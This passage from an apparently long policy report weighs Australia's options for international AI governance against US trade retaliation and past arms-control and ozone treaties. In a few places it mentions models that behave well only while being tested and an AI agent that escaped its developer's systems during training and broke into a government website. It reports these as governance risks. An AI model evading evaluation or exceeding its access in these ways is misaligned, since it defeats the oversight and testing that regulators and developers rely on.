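None of this is currently a legal conflict, because the Call, Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration are political statements. Incident reports are the most likely practical problem. If an American agency warned Australia in confidence about a dangerous model, passing the warning on would serve the Call's aim of shared reporting but conflict with Five Eyes secrecy. Australia could send a short public-safety notice to everyone and keep the technical details among allies. Cyber agencies already issue public warnings without revealing their sources.

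Giving evaluators access to models could cause a bigger dispute. The Call proposes that independent evaluators see enough of a model to judge its risks, while the San Francisco Declaration requires members to protect technologies, including software and knowledge, from unauthorised transfer. The United States could object if an international team that included people from outside the alliance examined an American model's weights. Evaluators from trusted countries could instead do the work that requires the most access and publish their conclusions.

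The sharpest conflict would arise if a future institution restricted trade with uncertified countries, because Australia might then have to limit its dealings with a Pax Silica partner. The Call does not propose this, so Australia can support it now and refuse such a rule later.

### Retaliation: threats and measures

Australia has already angered Washington over digital policy. Three cases show how the Americans have responded.

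| Australian policy | American response | Penalty linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Levy to fund news payments | Official criticism; calls for a trade investigation | None by late August 2026 |
| Social media ban for under-16s | Official criticism | None known |
| No copyright exemption for AI training | Companies press for a change and link it to investment | No government penalty known |

Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive in August 2026. Large platforms must reach payment deals with Australian publishers or pay 2.75% of their local digital advertising revenue, according to NetChoice, an American industry group that wants the US government to respond. The law applies to TikTok as well as Google, Meta and LinkedIn.

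The threats began earlier. In May, *Australia waits on retaliation from the US over the News Bargaining Incentive* (Gray, 2026) reported that Trump was expected to order officials to propose tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies. By the end of August, some Republicans were calling for retaliation against "loser country" Australia, according to *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges* (Gao, 2026). Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino said the levy would withstand an American investigation because it applies to platforms from any country (Maguire, 2026, *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe*).

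The social media ban has drawn a milder response. The US government listed it in an annual report on trade barriers, along with Australia's rules on medicines, meat imports and streaming. De Silva notes in *US gripes over Aussie TV, social media and drug rules* that Washington may use such complaints to justify higher tariffs.

The pressure over copyright has come from companies. Australasian Lawyer reported Anthropic's position in July in *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). In September, Anthropic and OpenAI asked a parliamentary inquiry to relax the rules, and Anthropic said it would consider conditions that supported Australian creators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI call for Australia to relax ban on training*. Anthropic agreed to lease space in a very large data centre in Queensland the same month, although the law had not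 changed. The companies may keep training elsewhere until the rules change, but they are still investing in Australia.

The United States did impose a 12.5% tariff on Australian goods on 24 July, but the reason it gave was that 60 economies, including Australia, had failed to act against forced labour. More than 40 of them, including China, Japan and New Zealand, face the same rate as Australia, according to Inside Retail's *Trump’s 12.5 per cent tariff reshapes the US playbook for Australian brands*. The tariff cannot have been a punishment for passing the news levy, which became law a month later, or for signing the Call.

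Trade Minister Don Farrell said the new US tariff broke Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, according to Xinhua's *New U.S. tariff "makes no sense", says Australia's deputy PM* (2026). If a formal trade agreement did not prevent the tariff, a political promise from Washington of access to AI may not hold either.

The US can also use trade law to punish countries for their digital rules. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce. USTR used it against Brazil over digital trade, ethanol and illegal deforestation, among other issues, and found Brazil's practices unreasonable. When a member of Congress asked in April about a digital case involving Australia and others, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his office was "quite focused" on the area, according to The Asia Business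 Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative*.

These cases suggest that signing a statement carries little risk. Trump has bluntly rejected global control of AI, but he has not announced a penalty for the Call's signatories. The planned Australian law is more likely to provoke American retaliation, because it would let a regulator penalise frontier developers, most of which are American. Industry groups would probably call it discriminatory, as they did the news levy.

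Australia can reduce this risk by applying the same rules to Chinese developers and by building on the White House Accord. Acting with other countries would make Australia stand out less but would not guarantee protection, since the forced-labour tariff applied to dozens of countries at once.

If Washington did retaliate, a tariff seems more likely than a ban on AI sales. A ban would lose American companies customers and work against Helberg's aim of making their systems the global default. Slower access to the newest models seems more plausible than a ban, because it would do the United States little harm and officials could cite security. Some in Congress would object. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who works on AI regulation, wants Australia and other Five Eyes partners to have priority access, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

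### What Australia can offer or withhold

Critical minerals are Australia's best asset. China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths and produces 98% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips. It has banned gallium exports before. Merchant projects that in 2030 Australian companies or mines will account for about 68% of the neodymium and praseodymium (rare earths used in magnets) processed outside China. The figure for gallium is about 32% by 2028–29, or 55% if a second plant goes ahead. These projections optimistically assume that every announced project opens on time and runs at full capacity.

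Withholding the minerals would be a poor threat because it would hurt Australian producers, push American buyers back towards China and go against the spirit of Pax Silica. Australia can more credibly offer extra supply, or decline to subsidise new plants that mainly serve American needs.

**Data-centre sites and energy** are useful because American developers are short of power. In Virginia, a new data centre can wait four to seven years for a grid connection. But Australia is one of several hosts. Large American cloud companies have announced about US$16.5 billion of investment in Australia, compared with US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$36.2 billion in India. The Queensland site that Anthropic will use has a planned capacity of 2.16 gigawatts, and a source told Reuters it would run models rather than train them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia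 AI Data Centre*.

Hosting training sites would give Australia more influence, and Anthropic is considering building one there. The government would have to settle any conditions, such as inspections, before construction. At that stage the company could still go elsewhere, but it would have a reason to agree.

Intelligence ties matter a great deal to both countries. Australia hosts the joint facility at Pine Gap, and the Signals Directorate is spending A$9.9 billion over ten years to expand its cyber capabilities. Australia could not credibly threaten to reduce this cooperation, because it would lose warnings it depends on. Offering the directorate's specialists for joint tests of AI models makes more sense.

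Research talent is a smaller asset. Kim and Brown cite a Stanford index in which half of Australia's leading AI authors and inventors hold doctorates, a share second only to Britain's. These people are free to work abroad, so the government cannot withhold them, but it can fund them to do safety research that American developers and agencies want.

With these assets, Australia could reasonably ask for advance notice of any restriction and an exemption that lets its cyber defenders keep the models they already use. The June order took effect at once and included neither. Both requests are more modest than Merchant's demand for full equality with American users, and Washington could grant them without giving up its power to control exports.

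## What do earlier treaties and coalitions suggest?

Australia has joined agreements that the United States rejected, and has helped design others that the United States wanted. In the five cases below, middle powers were good at starting coalitions, drafting texts and administering the agreements afterwards. The agreements' effects depended mainly on whether the countries that made the dangerous product took part. That is discouraging for AI rules that the United States and China don't join, although some of these agreements contain mechanisms worth copying.

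### The Australia Group

In early 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade, so several governments began requiring export licences for certain chemicals. Australia's first list had eight. But the lists differed between countries, and buyers tried to exploit the differences. According to the Australia Group's *History*, Australia proposed a meeting to align the controls, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985.

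The group still has no treaty. Members agree by consensus on common lists of chemicals, disease agents, equipment and related software, and each member applies them through its own export law. A government that refuses a sale notifies the others, which promise not to quietly approve the same sale. Australia is the permanent chair, and DFAT provides the secretariat. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) notes that this gives the group continuity but puts most of the work on one country.

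The United States was a founding member of the Australia Group, but Russia and China have never joined. Membership has grown to 42 countries and the European Union, though only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. Applicants have to show that they have effective export controls, but nobody inspects them after they join. Members compare cases and share intelligence, and each decides for itself which exports to license.

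The controls made chemical weapons harder, but not impossible, to build. McCormack reports in *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* that new suppliers appeared in Asia and Latin America, but they charged more and could not provide the same quantities. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to control such exports, and Brockmann finds that most countries that have introduced controls since then use some version of the group's lists. An informal group's lists had become close to a world standard, but this took 19 years, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 helped persuade other governments.

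Countries outside the arrangement have long resented it. Since 2021 China has won three UN General Assembly votes on resolutions that many states read as an attack on export control groups, with support from developing countries that feel shut out of useful technology. A closed group on AI would face the same complaint, and it would probably be stronger, because many more people want access to AI than to the chemicals used to make nerve gas.

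### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Members of the Australia Group saw export controls as a stopgap until governments could agree to ban chemical weapons. Diplomats had been discussing a ban since 1968 and negotiating intensively since 1984. By early 1992 the draft treaty ran to at least 220 pages, and about a fifth of it was still in brackets or footnotes that marked disagreements. Delegations dealt with the disputes one at a time, so nobody wanted to concede on one issue before knowing what they would get on the others.

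Australia drafted a complete text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its officials consulted other capitals, kept all the language that governments had already agreed, and wrote a compromise for every open question, including surprise inspections, the monitoring of ordinary chemical factories, seats on the executive council and who would pay. They left some procedures for a later commission. Foreign Minister Gareth Evans presented the text in Geneva on 19 March 1992, 23 delegations publicly praised it, and the chair of the talks drew heavily on it for the final version. Representatives of 130 states met in Paris to sign the convention the following January.

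McCormack believes the talks would not have finished in 1992 without the Australian draft, and Evans (1993) also said the strategy worked. Both are sympathetic sources, since Evans was the minister responsible and McCormack, an Australian law lecturer, set out to describe Australian achievements. Conditions were also unusually good, because the Cold War had ended, Washington and Moscow had agreed between themselves to destroy their stocks, and the General Assembly had urged negotiators to finish that year. Australia broke a deadlock among governments that already wanted a treaty. Even an excellent draft on frontier AI would not have the same effect while the United States rejects the whole idea of global governance.

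Australia's less famous preparatory work may be easier to repeat. In September 1989 it brought governments and chemical companies from 66 states to Canberra, the first time industry representatives from all the major producing countries had met to discuss carrying out the treaty. In 1991 it ran a workshop for chemists from the region, who practised an inspection at a factory in Melbourne. Australia could do this credibly because it had its own specialists, including the defence scientist Peter Dunn, who had served on the UN team that investigated Iraq. The AI Safety Institute could similarly rehearse an inspection at an Australian data centre, if the owner agreed.

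McCormack also considers the cynical explanation that Australia could look like a good international citizen while giving up little, because it had no chemical weapons and no large chemical industry to protect. He answers that Australia had a real interest in keeping such weapons out of its region, and that its distance from Cold War Europe gave it a different view of the problem. Both points could hold for AI too, since Australia has no frontier developer. But it depends on American models far more than it ever depended on anyone's chemical weapons, so it could lose more by leading this time.

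Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague check declared stockpiles and visit industrial plants. By July 2023, eight countries had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. More than nine-tenths of that belonged to Russia and the United States.

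A country's declaration can be incomplete. In May 2026 the OPCW reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions and chemicals in Syria, whose former government had joined the convention in 2013 and promised to hand everything over. The Australia Group (2026) also cites three OPCW reports that confirm the use of riot control agents as a weapon against Ukraine. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. If a government can hide munitions for a decade from an agency with laboratories and a legal right of entry, AI inspectors should expect to miss some violations too.

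### The Montreal Protocol

PauseAI, which campaigns for a treaty to pause the development of smarter-than-human AI, cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer as proof that smaller countries can make a difference. Australia acted early, ratifying the protocol in 1989 and passing a law that year to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. But the protocol is a weak example of smaller countries' influence, because the United States, the largest producer of these chemicals, was also one of the governments pushing hardest for controls.

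The Montreal Protocol is a better example of how to bring in countries that hesitate. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed in Montreal, and China and India stayed out. The protocol barred members from buying CFCs from non-members and later from selling to them, and it restricted trade in products that contained CFCs. A country that exported refrigerators or cars with air conditioning therefore risked losing customers if it stayed out. Developing countries were given ten extra years to meet their deadlines, and in 1990 members added a fund to pay those countries' costs of switching away from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member state now belongs, and the fund has provided more than US$4 billion.

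Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it lists, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040. Each government reports its own production and trade, and a committee tries to help those that fall behind before anyone considers penalties.

Scientists can also measure the gases in the air, a check that no government controls. Australia contributes through its station at Cape Grim in Tasmania. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising when reported production was close to zero. A year later another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal factories, and emissions soon fell.

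The protocol also lets members tighten the limits on chemicals it already lists without a new round of ratification. If they fail to reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds everyone. A similar rule would suit an AI agreement, which could use it to revise a capability threshold. Australia would have to accept that other countries might outvote it and that Parliament would not review each change in advance.

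### The Mine Ban Treaty

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. He was tired of negotiations in which any country could block progress. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Australia had at first preferred to negotiate in Geneva, where those three would take part, but it signed in December 1997. It ratified in January 1999 and destroyed about 128,000 mines later that year.

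Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines, and must clear mined land and help victims. The treaty had 166 members on 1 December 2025, and 31 states were outside it, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). Members report on their own compliance every year. The treaty has no standing inspectorate, so campaigners and researchers do much of the checking and publish findings on every country, including those that never joined.

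The landmine treaty worked well for about fifteen years. Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, legal trade nearly stopped, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. Since then, the wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine have undone part of the gain. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, 90% of them civilians (Global Issues, *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen*, 2025). Russia and Myanmar, both outside the treaty, used mines extensively.

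Members have also begun to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow within weeks. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five cited the threat from Russia. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) adds that Ukraine announced its withdrawal in June 2025.

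Finland later launched the Call for Control, in September 2026, so its government does not oppose international rules in general. It gave up a weapon when it felt safe and wanted it back when a neighbour that had never joined the treaty became more dangerous. A coalition that refused a powerful AI model would face the same pressure if attackers started using that model. Members would find it much easier to keep testing models and reporting incidents during a crisis than to keep refusing the model.

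### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed the same method as the mine ban but has achieved much less. Governments adopted it in 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. By December 2026, 75 states had ratified it and another 26 had signed. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The members called on those nine to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as AI enters command and early warning systems, but they have no means of checking whether any of them does.

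No nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of this treaty, but its supporters point to smaller effects. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had influenced Britain's new inquiry into its nuclear test veterans and a wider French law compensating people harmed by such tests.

Australia boycotted the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban treaty under a conservative government. The Labor government elected in 2022 has been friendlier. It changed Australia's General Assembly vote on the treaty from "no" to "abstain" and sent observers to the members' first three meetings. In 2018, Albanese proposed the motion that committed Labor to joining, and the party reaffirmed that commitment in July 2026. Under the text reproduced in ICAN Australia's *Labor Policy and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Labor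 will sign the treaty "after taking into account" the need to ensure effective verification, make it compatible with the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, and work towards universal support. A government could use that wording to justify joining next year or never joining.

Australia still has not signed. The Arabic-language news site El Badil (2026) reports that the deputy speaker, Sharon Claydon, attended the December conference but that Australia made no statement there. It also reports that Foreign Minister Penny Wong's office called the Non-Proliferation Treaty the best route to disarmament. That route is also in trouble, and DFAT's *Statement on the 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* (2026) expresses disappointment that four weeks of talks ended without agreement.

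Australia's alliance with the United States is the main obstacle to joining the nuclear weapons ban treaty. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Australia* judged in 2024 that Australian policy conflicted with only one of the treaty's prohibitions, the one on assisting or encouraging others, but the conflict is serious because Australia relies on American nuclear weapons to deter attack. Evans, who had championed the chemical weapons ban, said that joining would amount to "tearing up our U.S. alliance commitment". EIN Presswire's *Overly Cautious and AUKUS Focused* disagrees, noting that Australia joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions although the United States did not.

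Both comparisons are fair. Australia could give up landmines because its defence never depended on American ones, but its dependence on American AI looks more like its dependence on American nuclear weapons. The Call for Control asks for testing and reporting, which Australia can support while still using American models. A treaty that banned those models would put Australia in the same position as the nuclear ban treaty, which it has spent more than four years considering whether to sign.

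### How well AI fits

| Subject | Producers | Can outsiders count it? | Substitutes | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Few states, but many factories could make the ingredients | Stockpiles and factories, if declared or found | Other weapons | Little in weapons, a great deal in ordinary chemicals |
| CFCs | A limited number of chemical companies | Yes, in the atmosphere | Available within a few years | Modest |
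| Landmines | More than 50 countries at one time | Stockpiles yes, laid mines with difficulty | Other weapons | Very little |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states | Mostly | None, in their owners' view | Little |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mainly American and Chinese | Large data centres yes, copied weights no | Older or better-tested models | Enormous |

AI's small number of producers is its most promising feature for an international agreement, and makes it look more like CFCs than landmines. But it also gives two governments something close to a veto. The government of the leading AI developers does not want a deal in 2026, whereas the government of the leading CFC producer wanted one in the 1980s.

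Commercial interests make AI harder to regulate by treaty than CFCs were. CFCs brought in roughly 2% of the revenue of DuPont, the largest manufacturer, and the company expected to sell the replacements. A frontier developer has no other business to fall back on. This is a much bigger problem for a halt than for a testing rule, because a developer that passes the test can still sell its model, much as DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs. Montreal's approach of restricting trade with outsiders would therefore suit a testing rule reasonably well. Wealthier countries could also offer computing power or expertise to those that join, as a counterpart to the Montreal fund.

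Air samples exposed the illegal CFC-11 factories without anyone's permission, but the evidence of what an AI agent did in training is on its developer's own computers. The nearest equivalent to air samples is the server logs of the systems an agent enters, and in the Medicare case nobody in Australia noticed anything until OpenAI wrote to tell them. If many governments pooled such logs, they might spot a pattern that a developer had missed or kept to itself, though the logs would cover only agents that got out of their developers' systems.

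Speed is the other weak point. Governments needed about 15 months to go from the UN's findings on Iraq to the first Australia Group meeting. Axworthy's treaty took 14 months, which was exceptionally fast. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the UN's scientific panel found, it grows about four- to 13-fold in 15 months. An agreement that fixed its technical limits at the start of negotiations would be out of date by the time it was signed.

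### Is AI too different?

A sceptic could reject all five comparisons. Each involved a particular weapon or product that most people could live without, while AI is a general technology that businesses and governments badly want. An AI model can be copied onto a hard drive, unlike a nerve gas factory. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test, a problem that chemical inspectors don't face with the substances they check.

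The last objection is the hardest to answer, and no earlier treaty helps with it. The first is weaker than it looks. Many of the chemicals on the Australia Group's lists have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make both pen ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by covering any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. The ban therefore applied to the Novichok nerve agents years before members added them to its lists in 2019. AI rules could likewise cover any model that creates a certain danger, however much computation was used to make it. The comparison is imperfect, because the chemical rule depends on what the chemical is for, while AI rules would have to depend on the developer's precautions, as Australia's proposed failure-to-prevent offence would.

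Most lessons from these cases are also about governments, which have changed less than the technology. Governments still prefer to join when outsiders are penalised, and they still leave when they feel threatened. And if AI is unlike anything before it, history is no basis for expecting it to turn out well either. The Australian commentator Waleed Aly, whom PauseAI quotes, uses this point to argue for examining the technology more rigorously.

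### The Australia Group and AI-enabled weapons

One of the five precedents, a group Australia founded, could deal with part of the AI problem directly. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) argues that AI may help novices make chemical and biological weapons, and that Australia should make this a priority in the group. It also recommends that Australia introduce incident reporting and mandatory rules for general-purpose AI at home, and review how it regulates companies that make DNA to order.

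The group has approached AI cautiously. After its July 2025 meeting in Sydney, the Australia Group (2025) said that members had discussed AI and noted "both its benefits and risks". Its June 2026 statement from Paris repeats the phrase. Neither statement announces controls on AI models, though members keep their detailed work confidential and may have done more than the statements show.

As a fairly small first step, members could add specialised AI tools for designing dangerous pathogens or toxins to the lists, which already cover some software and technology for making these weapons. They could also agree on how to test whether a general model gives dangerous help, which would involve the AI safety institutes. The United States is already a member, and the group leaves every licensing decision to national governments, which is close to the kind of cooperation the Trump administration says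 it accepts. As chair, Australia can put these proposals on the agenda without founding a new body.

Export licences suit chemicals better than AI models. Brockmann notes that countries already disagree about how their controls apply to software and technology stored in the cloud, and that list-based controls struggle when the technical details keep changing. Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no sale to license. China is not a member of the group, so the controls would not cover Chinese models, and adding AI to the lists would give Beijing another example to cite when it complains about closed clubs. Members meet only about twice a year and need consensus for every change.

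Even if all of that went well, the group would cover only misuse involving chemical or biological weapons. Australia would need another forum for incidents such as an agent breaking into a government website during training. Australia could still borrow the group's method of inviting the countries that already had rules, comparing their lists, and agreeing that none would quietly undercut the others. By early 2027, Australia expects to have its own bill to bring to such a meeting.
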